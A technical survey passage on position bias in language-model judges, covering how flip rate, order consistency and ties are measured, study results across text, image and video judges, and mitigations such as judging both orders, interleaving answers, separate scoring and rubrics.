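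There is good evidence that position bias is linked to answers being close in quality. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that the bias depends strongly on the quality gap between answers and only weakly on the length of the prompt's components. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found almost no similar link with how closely the wording of news summaries matched. Textual similarity, on a measure with a maximum of 1, averaged 0.876 for pairs that flipped and 0.868 for pairs that did not. This is weak evidence against the model, because all the summaries were near-paraphrases of one another. Similar wording also doesn't imply similar quality, since changing a single digit can make a right answer wrong.

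The model's weakest assumption is that the position bias b is the same for every pair. Zarei and colleagues found that moving the article from before the summaries to after them could reverse which slot a judge favours, so b depends on the prompt as well as the judge. It could also differ between types of pair, such as hallucination pairs and reasoning pairs.

### One hundred pairs, five measures

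Suppose a deterministic judge evaluates 100 pairs of responses in both orders. It is right in both orders on 60 pairs and wrong in both on 10. On 24 pairs it picks whichever response comes first, and on the other 6 it picks whichever comes second.

With the better answer always first, the judge is right on 60 + 24 = 84 pairs. With the better answer always second, it is right on 60 + 6 = 66. The usual measures follow from these counts:

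- **Random-order accuracy** is the expected share of correct verdicts when each pair appears once in a random order: (84 + 66) / 2 = 75%.
- **Both-order accuracy** is the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders: 60%.
- **Flip rate** is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same slot twice: 24 + 6 = 30%.
- **Order consistency** is the share on which it picks the same answer twice: 60 + 10 = 70%.
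- **The forward–reverse gap** is accuracy with the better answer first minus accuracy with it second: 84 − 66 = 18 points.

Without ties, order consistency is 100% minus the flip rate. Random-order accuracy is both-order accuracy plus half the flip rate (60% + 15% = 75%), because when the judge's verdict flips, it is right in exactly one order.

The next table compares this judge with four others. The first four number columns count pairs out of 100.

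| Judge | Right twice | Wrong twice | Always first | Always second | Random-order accuracy | Both-order accuracy | Flip rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 60 | 10 | 24 | 6 | 75% | 60% | 30% | 18 |
| Balanced flips | 60 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 75% | 60% | 30% | 0 |
| No flips | 75 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 75% | 75% | 0% | 0 |
| Mostly wrong | 10 | 60 | 24 | 6 | 25% | 10% | 30% | 18 |
| First slot only | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 100% | 100 |

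Random-order accuracy is 75% for the first three judges, although one never flips and the other two flip on almost a third of pairs. The flip rate doesn't distinguish the example judge from one that is usually wrong. Both-order accuracy counts both flips and stable errors as failures. A judge that is right twice on 60 pairs and wrong twice on 40 would have the same both-order accuracy as the example judge, 60%, but its random-order accuracy would be 60% instead of 75%.

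The gap is zero for the judge with balanced flips because its 15 first-slot pairs cancel its 15 second-slot pairs. Such a judge might favour the first slot on image descriptions and the second on mathematics. Norman and colleagues use the distance between the share of first-slot verdicts and one half, which has the same weakness. For the example judge, 118 of 200 verdicts go to the first slot, so the distance is 0.09, half the gap. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of language models as judges, avoids the cancellation by reporting the shares of cases biased towards the first and second slots separately.

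The two accuracies alone don't determine the flip rate. If a judge scores 84% in one order and 66% in the other, it could be right in both orders on anywhere from 50% to 66% of pairs, so its flip rate could be anywhere from 50% down to 18%. Researchers therefore need to keep both verdicts for each pair.

A judge's measured accuracy depends on how the benchmark orders the answers. With the fixed random order of Multimodal RewardBench, the example judge would score about 75%. VL-RewardBench's majority vote over random orders would give the same expected score, because on a pair where the judge always picks the first answer, each run is right half the time, and so is the vote. The text benchmark RewardBench puts every preferred answer first. There the example judge would score 84%, and a judge that always picks the first answer would score 100%, so Norman and colleagues randomised the positions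 before using it.

With 100 pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 9 points either way for the 30% flip rate and about 10 points for the 18-point gap.

Papers use several names for these quantities. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) calls the flip rate the "conflict rate", and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) calls it the "inconsistency rate". *AesRM* (Han, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies the same test to a reward model that compares videos and calls the result a position-bias score.

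The flip rate counts only changed verdicts, so it misses smaller shifts in a judge's preference. If a judge outputs scores or probabilities, researchers can measure the average distance between its judgments in the two orders, as *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) does. In the table for the d + b model, the pair with a gap of 1.0 does not flip, but its probability falls from 0.82 to 0.62 after the swap.

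### What a tie option changes

Some prompts let the judge call the answers equal. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests judges on responses that contain advertising, expects a stable judge to reverse its A and B verdicts after a swap and keep its ties. Each pair then has four possible outcomes, which Zarei and colleagues count separately. They give these figures for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with the article placed before the summaries:

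| Outcome over both orders | Ties forbidden | Ties allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer wins twice | 72.9% | 48.2% |
| Same slot wins twice | 27.1% | 12.8% |
| Tie in one order only | – | 26.4% |
| Tie in both orders | – | 12.6% |

The tie option cuts the flip rate by more than half. But when a pair is judged a tie in only one order, its verdict has also changed with position, and counting those pairs raises total disagreement from 27.1% to 39.2%. A paper could therefore report the same verdicts as an improvement or a deterioration, depending on whether it counts them.

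The d + b model shows how this can happen. Suppose the judge declares a tie whenever its log-odds lie between −0.6 and 0.6, and b is again 0.5. The pair with a gap of 1.0 has log-odds of 1.5 in one order and −0.5 in the other, so the judge picks X in the first order and declares a tie in the second. When ties were forbidden, it picked X in both. The pair with a gap of 0.3 has log-odds of 0.8 and 0.2, so the judge again picks X and then declares a tie. The tie option removes the only flip, but the verdicts on both pairs now depend on the order.

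Accuracy depends on how researchers score ties. If the example judge called a tie in both orders on all 30 pairs it used to flip, its flip rate would be zero and its order consistency 100%, but it would still identify the better answer on only 60 pairs. Its accuracy would be 60% if ties count as errors, 75% if each earns half a point, and 86% if researchers exclude them. Formulas can also involve an unstated choice about ties. Han and colleagues count a pair as biased when the sign of the preference is the same in both orders. Taken literally, this would include a pair the judge calls equal both times, since the sign is zero in both orders.

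*Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024) forbids ties, but when ranking models it counts a verdict that changes when the answers are swapped as a tie. This is convenient for ranking, but it makes a strong position bias look the same as two equally good answers. Forced choices also lose information that later analysis can't restore. Zhang, Meng and colleagues prove that the same forced-choice results are consistent with almost any underlying share of ties.

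Exact duplicates test whether a judge can recognize a tie, because two copies of the same answer cannot differ in quality. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, gave Meta's Llama-3.1-8B 40 such pairs of ordinary text, and it rated every pair equal. But when they gave it 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same checklist of requirements, it picked the same slot in both orders on 58. Passing the duplicate test is therefore weak evidence of how a judge will handle pairs that are close in quality but differ in wording.

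A judge can also avoid position bias by calling too many ties. With a stricter prompt, Qwen2.5-32B stopped naming winners among the equal pairs. But when one answer met exactly one more requirement than the other, the rate at which it picked that answer fell from 94% to 50%, with the missed cases becoming ties. When a judge can call ties, a low flip rate should therefore be reported with the share of pairs on which the judge consistently names a winner.

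### Sampling noise and the control for it

At a sampling temperature of 0, a judge that outputs only a verdict gives the more likely one, so with b = 0.5 a gap of 1.0 never flips and a gap of 0.3 always does. At temperature 1, the judge draws each verdict from its probabilities. The chance that one verdict in each order lands on the same slot is

p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂

With sampled verdicts, the flip rate is 42% for the gap of 1.0 and 52% for the gap of 0.3. Sampling pushes both rates towards one half and leaves them only 10 percentage points apart. Even an unbiased judge (b = 0) would have a flip rate of 39% at a gap of 1.0, so a swap test with one sampled verdict per order would make it look badly biased. Sampling also lowers both-order accuracy. At the same gap, the unbiased judge would be right 73% of the time in each order but only 53% of the time in both orders at once.

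The control is to repeat the judgment without changing the order. For an unbiased judge, two runs in the same order disagree as often as two runs in opposite orders. Position bias makes the opposite-order runs disagree more, and the excess has a simple form:

flip rate − average disagreement within an order = (p₁ − p₂)²

For the gap of 1.0 with b = 0.5, repeated runs disagree 30% of the time with X first and 47% with Y first, or 38% on average. The flip rate is 42%, so the excess is about 4 points. The excess looks small because it is the square of the 20-point shift in probability that position causes (0.20² = 0.04). Subtracting second-slot flips from first-slot flips recovers the 20 points (31% − 11%), since noise adds equally to both. That difference can cancel across pairs with opposite biases, but the excess cannot because it is a square.

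Repeating judgments in a single order is not enough to measure position bias. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reran judges with the reference answer always first and found that verdicts changed most on pairs close to a tie. The paper acknowledges that a preference for one slot would not average out across these repeats and could shift the win rates. It suggests swapping the answer order in a few near-tie pairs as a quick check.

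Some reported figures mix random noise with position bias. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) defines "flip rate" as the share of 50 repeated verdicts that differ from the majority verdict, and reports an average of 13.6%. The order of the answers was random across those runs, so position could account for some of the differences. Zhao and colleagues separate the two by collecting ten verdicts in each order, measuring agreement within each order, and then comparing every verdict from one order with every verdict from the other, for 100 pairs. Half of the ten runs use a slightly reworded prompt, so their measure of noise also includes some sensitivity to wording.

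Temperature 0 reduces noise but doesn't always remove it. In that study, only 13 of 20 models gave the same verdict every time at temperature 0. Noise is a greater problem for judges that reason before answering, because a different rationale can lead to a different verdict. Zarei and colleagues sent several judges the same forced-choice prompts three times. GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, changed 1.6% of its verdicts between runs, compared with a flip rate of about 46%, so nearly all its flips came from position. The reasoning model GPT-OSS-120b changed 14.9% of its verdicts between runs, compared with a flip rate between 21% and 26%, so noise could account for well over half of its flips.

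## How strong position bias is and what drives it

Position bias varied widely among the judges researchers tested in 2025 and 2026. On the same 1,000 pairs of news summaries, one judge picked the same position in both orders for 11% of pairs, and another did so for 80%. In studies from 2023 and 2024, judges most often favoured the first answer. The newer studies found bias toward both positions, more often toward the second.

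### Tests on text

The 11% and 80% come from *BayesJudge*. Zhang, Meng and colleagues gave three judges pairs from SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries of news articles. The judges ran at temperature 0 and could call a tie. Out of 1,000 pairs, the verdict changed with the order on these numbers:

| Judge | First slot twice | Second slot twice | Tie in one order only |
|---|---|---|---|
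| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 36 |

All three judges favour the second slot. Based on an offset the paper fits for each judge, if two summaries were equally good and the judge named a winner, Claude Haiku 4.5 would pick the second about 99% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 76% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 55%.

Zarei and colleagues also used news summaries, giving each judge 1,200 pairs and allowing no ties. The longer summary had won 74% of decided comparisons between drafts whose length was not controlled, so they held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length. The longer summary then won 57%. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and in two layouts, one with the article before the summaries and one with it after.

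| Judge | Article before: first slot twice | Article before: second slot twice | Article after: first slot twice | Article after: second slot twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 12.3% |

Flip rates range from 24% (GPT-OSS-120b, with the article after the responses) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1, with the article before them). In seven of the eight settings, the judge favours the response next to the article.

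Rates this high leave few consistent judgments for ranking the summaries. The 200 articles have four summaries each, which gives 800 sets of three. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs in only 117 of those sets. The consistent sets were rarely circular, with at most 1.7% containing a cycle in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

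In *LLMAdBench*, the two candidates are the same answer with the same advertisement inserted at different points. Eight general models answered six questions about each of 1,548 such pairs, once with the advertisement marked as sponsored and once without the mark. The judges were instructed not to reason step by step. On average, 31.4% of verdicts changed when the order of the two candidates was reversed, counting changes to or from a tie. Averages for individual judges ranged from 24% for Grok 4.1 to 44% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

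The next table shows which version each judge prefers overall (one of the six questions) when the advertisement is marked. The last column uses the paper's estimated order effect for each judge and excludes ties.

| Judge | Verdicts that changed | Chance of picking the first of two equally good versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 49% |
| Kimi-K3 | 15% | 45% |
| Grok 4.1 | 18% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 36% |
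| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32% | 56% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 33% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40% | 31% |

Six judges favor the version shown second, Llama 4 Maverick favors the one shown first, and GPT-5.4 favors neither position overall. GPT-5.4 still changed 13% of its verdicts, so those changes are either noise or biases that cancel across pairs. The human annotators, who also saw the versions in random order, chose the first 51% of the time when they named a winner.

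*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* introduces SAGE, a test suite that covers general questions, including mathematics, safety and following instructions. In a preliminary test on 1,120 pairs of answers, swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict in 25.3% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama3-8B. These figures include changes to or from a tie, and they don't show which position the judges favoured.

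### Judges of video

Han and colleagues trained AesRM to compare two generated videos on colour and lighting, visual fidelity, and camera work. Their benchmark has about 2,500 pairs labelled by experts in aesthetics. They report that AesRM is more accurate and has lower position bias than earlier models.

The test is probably easier than real use because of how the pairs were chosen. For each prompt, four video generators produced one candidate each, and the experts picked the best and the worst. A judge therefore sees two videos that differ clearly in quality, at least to an expert. During reinforcement learning, it would have to compare several outputs of a single model, which tend to be much closer in quality.

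### One judge, five rates

GPT-4o-mini took part in three of these studies, and its results show how much depends on the test:

| Test | Pairs | What counts as a change | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE, answers from six different models | 9,750 | any change, ties allowed | 16.4% |
| Zarei and colleagues, article before | 1,200 | same slot twice, no ties | 28.0% |
| *BayesJudge* | 1,000 | same slot twice, ties allowed | 30.0% |
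| Zarei and colleagues, article after | 1,200 | same slot twice, no ties | 45.9% |
| SAGE, answers all from one model | 9,750 | any change, ties allowed | 50.2% |

Its highest rate is three times its lowest, so a rate of 25% in one paper and 40% in another doesn't show that the first judge is less biased. The studies differ in how close the answers are, whether judges can call ties and how the paper counts them, where the source text appears, and how much random variation the settings allow. SAGE ran its main tests at each model's default temperature, so its rates also include sampling noise. Comparisons are more reliable within one study, where all the judges see the same pairs and prompt.

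The wording of the prompt can alter a judge's position bias. Zarei and colleagues added a tie option, which GPT-4o-mini used in 0.5% of verdicts when the article came after the summaries. Even so, the share of verdicts favoring the first summary rose from 37% to 60%, so the model's bias switched from the second slot to the first. DeepSeek-V3.1 also almost never called a tie, but adding the option raised its flip rate from 53% to 70% when the article came first. Across all settings, the option changed 10% to 24% of the verdicts in which the judge named a winner both times, so differences of a few points between judges mean little.

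### Small quality gaps

The d + b model predicts more flips when the two answers are close in quality. SAGE tests this with two sets of answers to the same 650 questions. In the easy set, six models of very different ability each wrote one answer per question. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six. All thirteen judges were less consistent on the hard set. Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent on 7% of pairs in the easy set and 25% in the hard set. The rate rose from 14% to 44% for GPT-5-Chat and from 22% to 57% for Llama-3.1-8B.

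The result doesn't depend on Gemini's writing style. When the researchers had a Qwen model write the hard answers instead, the rate for the judge they retested moved only from 38.8% to 38.6%. But random variation also increases on close pairs, as the human results show. When the researchers gave the two orders of each pair to different people, the verdicts conflicted on 15% of easy pairs and 33% of hard ones. Much of that is probably ordinary disagreement rather than position bias.

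*LLMAdBench* offers a cleaner comparison because only the question changes, while the pairs and judges stay the same. Swapping the order of the two versions changed 25% of verdicts on which version's advertisement is easier to notice, and 43% of verdicts on which advertisement the judge would be more likely to click. The text answers the first question fairly directly but provides very little evidence for the second. GPT-5.4 was the most consistent judge on overall preference, yet it changed about half of its verdicts on clicking.

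Small quality gaps between responses can't fully explain position bias. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged the same SummEval pairs in both orders, and one picked the same slot both times on 80% of them, while the other did so on 11%. Human raters declared ties in only 15% of their comparisons of these pairs, so people could see a difference in most of them. The quality gap affects which pairs a judge decides inconsistently, but judges also differ greatly in how strongly they favor one slot.

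A judge can also change its criteria from one comparison to the next, which SAGE calls situational preference. When judges wrote one set of criteria for each question and applied it to every pair of answers, inconsistency on the hard set fell by 16%. Shifting criteria therefore seem to explain a modest share of the inconsistency.

For images and video, position bias depends on how much difference the judge can detect between the two responses. Han and colleagues found that InternVL 3.5, a strong open vision-language model, identified the type of shot composition in an image only about 20% of the time. If a judge can't identify shot composition, two videos that differ mainly in composition will look the same to it, even if the difference is obvious to an expert. Position could then decide the verdict even on pairs that people find easy to judge.

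### Attention and the layout of the prompt

Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences a language model's next one. Zarei and colleagues cite research showing that attention in standard language models favours early positions, and other research showing that models use information best when it is at the beginning or end of a long text. If attention to early tokens directly caused position bias, judges would favour the first answer. Most of the judges above favour the second, so this explanation is at best incomplete.

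Zarei and colleagues' own results suggest that distance from the source text matters more. DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120b all favoured the first summary when the article came before the summaries and the second when it came after. A judge has to check each summary against the article, which may be easier for the summary next to it. However, GPT-4o-mini favoured the second slot in both layouts, as it did in *BayesJudge*.

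The pattern doesn't hold in *LLMAdBench*. Its prompt places the conversation and question before both versions, so the first version is next to the shared material, yet six of the eight judges lean towards the second. A question is much shorter than an article and needs less checking, which might explain the difference. These experiments show that layout affects the bias, but they can't show how because none of them alters attention inside a model.

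### Long visual input

An image can take up hundreds or thousands of tokens, and a video many more. This length could increase position bias in two ways. When a judge compares two written answers about one image, the image is shared material, like the article in the summary study, and the judge might favor the answer next to it. When the candidates are videos, swapping them moves two very long stretches of input, and the judge may retain less detail from one than from the other.

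Both ideas are plausible, but there is little direct evidence for either. Shi and colleagues found that prompt length has a weak effect in text, but this may not hold for extra video frames. A direct test would keep the answers fixed, vary the resolution or number of frames, and place the image before the answers in some runs and after them in others.

### Habits from training

Two models with similar architectures can have very different biases, which suggests that training plays a part. The clearest evidence comes from *LLMAdBench*, which tested Qwen3-8B on marked advertisements before and after extra training. At first the model agreed with people on 78% of the cases where they preferred the second version, but on only 20% of those where they preferred the first. After DPO training on human preferences, with the pairs shown in both orders, it agreed on 67% and 49%. The training cut the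 gap from 58 points to 18 without changing the architecture, so most of the original imbalance came from what the model had learned.

On SAGE's hard set, five of six judges fine-tuned for evaluation were more consistent than their base models. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B into Skywork-Critic, for example, lowered its inconsistency from 57% to 44%. The exception was JudgeLRM-3B, whose inconsistency rose from its base model's 69% to 76%. The researchers blame biased judgments in its training data. The data can't be the only cause, because inconsistency fell from 82% to 64% in the 7B version of JudgeLRM. They suggest that the smaller model was more likely to overfit to flaws in the data.

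Training data is also hard to examine in commercial models. Claude Haiku 4.5 might favour the second answer because of its preference data, its general training text or some interaction with the prompt, and a swap test can't separate these causes.

### Whether writing a rationale helps

A rationale could reduce position bias by uncovering a real difference between the answers. It could also strengthen the bias if the judge starts out leaning slightly towards one slot and then argues for it. Models can argue for a conclusion they already have. When Han and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro an expert's verdict and asked it to explain it, the model sometimes described colour defects that weren't in the video.

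Zarei and colleagues tested a form of reasoning they call reflection. The judge first writes an analysis of each summary separately, without naming a winner. It then compares the two summaries, with both analyses in the prompt, on consistency with the article, informativeness, coherence and fluency. These are the flip rates over all four criteria when the judge had to pick a winner:

| Judge | Article before: no reflection | Article before: reflection | Article after: no reflection | Article after: reflection |
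|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.8% | 61.6% | 82.2% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 26.7% | 49.9% | 34.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 32.8% | 40.9% | 34.1% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 40.3% | 45.1% | 37.5% | 30.9% |

Reflection lowered the rate in five settings and raised it in three. Only three changes exceed the paper's allowance for noise and prompt wording, and all three are reductions: GPT-4o-mini with the article first, and GPT-5-mini in both layouts. Both models did little or no reasoning of their own in these tests, so reflection could help them more than it could help GPT-OSS-120b.

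This evidence favours reasoning, but it applies to a particular design, in which the judge writes each analysis without seeing the other summary. The analyses are therefore the same in both orders. A judge such as R1-Reward writes a new comparison after reading both answers, so the order can influence its rationale.

SAGE contains some evidence on ordinary reasoning. GPT-OSS-120b became slightly more consistent as its reasoning effort increased from low to high. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was inconsistent on 40% of hard pairs, compared with 47% for the related DeepSeek-V3. Most of that difference came from mathematics (28% against 49%), where working through the problem can reveal which answer is right. The two models were almost equal on questions that demand precise instruction-following. Even the mathematics result is uncertain evidence that reasoning helps, because the later DeepSeek-V3.1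 did even better on mathematics (21%) but was no more consistent than DeepSeek-V3 overall.

Debate can also make a judge less consistent. SAGE tested ChatEval, in which several copies of one model argue in different roles before they decide. On hard pairs, debate raised inconsistency from 39% to 65% with Qwen3-4B but lowered it from 65% to 52% with the larger Qwen3-30B. On easy pairs, it made both models less consistent.

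*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* finds that the probabilities a judge assigns to the possible verdicts are more concentrated after it writes a rationale, which is one way reasoning could do harm. When Llama-3.1-8B ranked pairs from RewardBench, the standard deviation of its judgments, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.22 with reasoning and 0.32 without. For GPT-4o, it was 0.002 with reasoning and 0.065 without.

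Suppose that without writing a rationale, a judge prefers answer X with probability 0.69 in one order and 0.45 in the other. These probabilities suggest that the judge is unsure. If it writes a rationale in each order and settles on the answer it already favored, the probabilities could become 0.99 and 0.01. The flip rate at temperature 0 would be the same, but the judge would appear confident in two opposite judgments.

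Reasoning still improved accuracy for the weaker judges. The paper combines the verdicts from both orders and gives half a point for a tie. By this measure, Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.9% on RewardBench with reasoning and 58.9% without, while GPT-4o scored 88.4% with reasoning and 89.7% without. Some small models had preferences that did not show in their verdicts. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with human preferences, Mistral-7B's verdicts scored 51.5% with reasoning, close to the 50% a judge would get if its two verdicts always cancelled out. Averaging the probabilities behind those verdicts gave 73.5%, so on many pairs the model probably favoured the better answer, but too weakly to overcome its preference for one position.

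A small judge may not need to write a full rationale to compare answers better. Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained for evaluation, scored 75.4% on MT-Bench when it reasoned before ranking the two answers and only 33.4% when it ranked them directly, using averaged probabilities in both cases. When it instead gave each answer its own score in the same prompt, it reached 80.9% without written reasoning. The paper suggests that the scores serve as an intermediate step, since the judge has to assess each answer before a winner is chosen.

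## Methods that reduce position bias

Developers can reduce position bias by changing how they query a judge or how they train it. Changes to the query work with any judge, including commercial models that developers can't retrain, but most add computation to every comparison. Training takes substantial resources up front, but each comparison afterward can use no more computation than before.

### Judging both orders

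The simplest correction is to judge each pair in both orders and combine the results. If the judge outputs probabilities, developers can average them. In the d + b model, for the pair with a gap of 0.3, the judge gives X a 69% chance when X comes first and 45% when Y does. The average is 57%, so X wins. In this model, the average is above 50% whenever the judge rates X higher, however large the offset b is.

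If a judge returns only a verdict and picks a different answer when the order is swapped, each answer gets one vote, and the usual rule is to call a tie. This rule turns many close pairs into ties and leaves few winners when the judge is strongly biased. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave different verdicts in the two orders on 908 of 1,000 pairs of news summaries, so the rule would leave at most 92 pairs with a winner.

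Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, correctly object that judging each pair in both orders doubles the time and doesn't make the judge itself more reliable. Judging twice also can't fix an error that the judge makes in both orders. But when the two verdicts disagree, recording a tie is still better than reporting a confident verdict that depends on the order.

Judging each pair once, in a random order, takes less compute. Position bias then favors neither answer on average, but each verdict still depends on the order, which adds noise.

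*One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026) measures how much judging in only one order distorts rewards when a judge's verdicts train an image generator. The generator produces eight images for each prompt, and the judge compares them in pairs. One version of the training shows the judge each pair once, with the earlier image first, and the other shows each pair in both orders. In the one-order version, the first image shown won 62.5% of 716,800 comparisons. The average reward therefore fell from 0.625 for the first image generated to 0.376 for the last, although the order of generation is unrelated to quality. With both orders, the average reward stayed at 0.50.

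One-order training finished 3.84 points behind, but the one-order version was 16.4 points behind when the judge only had to choose the best of eight images. The gap was probably smaller in training because the favoured images differ from prompt to prompt, so errors partly cancel over a long run, whereas an error in one best-of-eight choice is not offset by the others. The paper presents position bias as consistent with these results, but not as their proven cause.

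Judging both orders can also clean up training data. *DT2IT-MRM* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) has several multimodal models judge each disputed pair in both orders, takes the majority verdict as the label, and discards ties. Discarding ties is harmless when data is plentiful, but it probably removes many close comparisons of the kind a reward model has to make during reinforcement learning.

### Splitting and aligning the answers

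Li, Wang and colleagues developed PORTIA, which breaks two written answers into parts and interleaves them. With three parts each, the judge reads the first part of A, the first part of B, the second part of A, and so on. Neither answer then comes entirely before the other, and matching content is close together. The procedure has four steps:

1. Find the sentence boundaries in each answer, or suitable breaks in any code.
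2. Cut both answers at these boundaries into the same number of parts, with roughly equal lengths. Judge the interleaved text twice, once with A's parts leading and once with B's. If the verdicts agree, return that verdict.
3. If they disagree, search for the cuts that make corresponding parts share the most words, and judge in both orders again.
4. If the verdicts still disagree, return no verdict.

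PORTIA therefore includes both-order judging and needs two to four judge calls per pair. The word-overlap score in step 3 is the number of distinct words two parts share, divided by the number in whichever part has more. Li, Wang and colleagues chose it over a neural similarity measure because it needs very little computation.

The paper tested six models as judges on answers to the 80 MT-Bench questions. Its count of 11,520 answer pairs comes from 640 distinct pairs, each judged by all six models with three forms of prompt. The next table shows order consistency when the prompt asks directly which answer is better.

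| Judge | Original prompt | With PORTIA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.4% | 97.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.1% | 88.6% |
| Qwen | 63.1% | 78.1% |
| ChatGLM2 | 38.4% | 61.7% |
| Llama 2 | 36.4% | 68.8% |
| Claude 2 | 28.3% | 83.3% |

The gains depend on the prompt format. When Qwen had to give its preference on a rating scale, consistency rose only from 8.1% to 9.4%.

Splitting can also make a judge inconsistent on pairs it had judged consistently. PORTIA fixed 71% of GPT-3.5's inconsistent pairs in the table, or about 15% of all pairs. Overall consistency rose by only 10 percentage points, so about 5% of all pairs must have changed from consistent to inconsistent.

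Part of the improvement also comes from the procedure itself, because PORTIA gets a second attempt whenever the first fails. A judge that chose at random would agree with itself 50% of the time on the first attempt and 75% of the time after two, so Llama 2's rise to 69% is weak evidence of better judgment. A small human study provides better evidence, since its five participants agreed more often with GPT-3.5 using PORTIA than with GPT-4 alone. With PORTIA, GPT-3.5 also matched GPT-4's verdicts 88% of the time at less than a tenth of the cost.

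PORTIA could work for written answers about a photograph if they are long enough to split. It doesn't transfer easily to comparisons between two generated images, because cutting the images into strips and alternating them would hide the composition that the judge has to assess.

### Scoring each answer separately

A judge that scores each answer separately can't favour one because of its position. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained some text judges to compare pairs of answers and others to score single answers, using the same 22,000 synthetic preference pairs. The single-answer judge writes its reasoning and then a score from 0 to 10, with up to one decimal place. Since the data contains no scores, the judge earns a reward when it scores the preferred answer higher than the rejected one.

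The table shows results on PPE Correctness, a set of answers to questions with checkable solutions. The last column shows accuracy, averaged over the two answer orders for the pairwise judges and counting each tie as half a point for the single-answer judges.

| Judge | Correct regardless of order | Flips or ties | Accuracy with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, pairwise | 39.1% | 36.8% | 58.8% |
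| 8B, single answers | 53.8% | 9.4% | 58.5% |
| 70B, pairwise | 61.2% | 21.9% | 72.6% |
| 70B, single answers | 65.0% | 13.7% | 71.9% |

Scoring answers separately does much better on the strict measure in the first column, especially for the smaller model, but the difference disappears with half credit. Separate scoring makes the judge more decisive and removes its dependence on order, but the judge is now consistently wrong on some of the pairs where its verdict used to change with the order.

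Ties are a greater problem when quality is a matter of taste. On PPE Preference, which contains human choices between chatbot answers, the 70B single-answer judge picked the preferred answer 50.6% of the time, compared with 66.3% for the pairwise judge. Averaging 32 sampled scores for each answer raised its accuracy to 65.1%, because averages are rarely equal. The judge gets enough information from seeing each answer separately to rank most pairs, but a single score is too coarse to express it.

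Scores are also hard to interpret. Li, Wang and colleagues asked a judge to score answers on three numerical ranges and found that the scores didn't convert cleanly from one range to another.

Scoring two answers separately takes two outputs, which in J1 are 300 to 400 tokens long, while one pairwise comparison takes about 500 tokens. With more answers, separate scoring takes less compute than comparing every pair. Eight answers need eight scores but form 28 pairs, which require 56 comparisons if each pair is judged in both orders.

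Scalar reward heads are also unaffected by response order, but they can be less accurate than generative judges. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), a scalar probe on a 32-billion-parameter model scored 59.9% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, while the same model scored 64.6% as a generative judge.

Developers can also check joint scores against separate ones. To build new training data, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues have GPT-5.2 score several answers together and then each one alone. They keep a pair only if both sets of scores rank its two answers in the same order. Their reward model uses a scalar head, but part of its training data puts two images in the prompt and treats "Image 1 is better than Image 2" as the response to be scored. Image order can then affect even a scalar head's score, so the researchers shuffle the images.

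### Fixing a rubric first

A judge without stated criteria can justify either answer by choosing criteria that favour that answer. A rubric fixes the criteria before the judge sees the answers. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a multimodal model writes five candidate rubrics for each labelled pair of images, explaining why people preferred one. A second call checks whether each rubric leads to the right choice on that pair. About 87% pass on the first try, and the model revises the rest up to five times or discards them. It then merges the surviving rubrics into a single list, which the judge uses for every later comparison.

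As few as 100 labelled pairs are enough to build the list, and the judge needs no training. Each comparison still takes one call, with a longer prompt. But the check uses the same pair the rubric came from, so a rubric can pass by describing the winning image instead of stating a general standard.

The researchers tested three judges on HPDv3, a collection of human preferences between generated images. Forward order is the order in the dataset, and reverse order swaps the two images. The guided version also gives the rubric writer examples of human preferences, with reasons, from the benchmark's training data.

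| Judge | Rubric | Forward | Reverse | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | none | 84.5% | 49.9% | 34.6 |
| | automatic | 86.0% | 54.4% | 31.6 |
| | guided | 90.1% | 79.8% | 10.3 |
| GPT-5 | none | 88.7% | 56.1% | 32.6 |
| | automatic | 90.2% | 62.0% | 28.2 |
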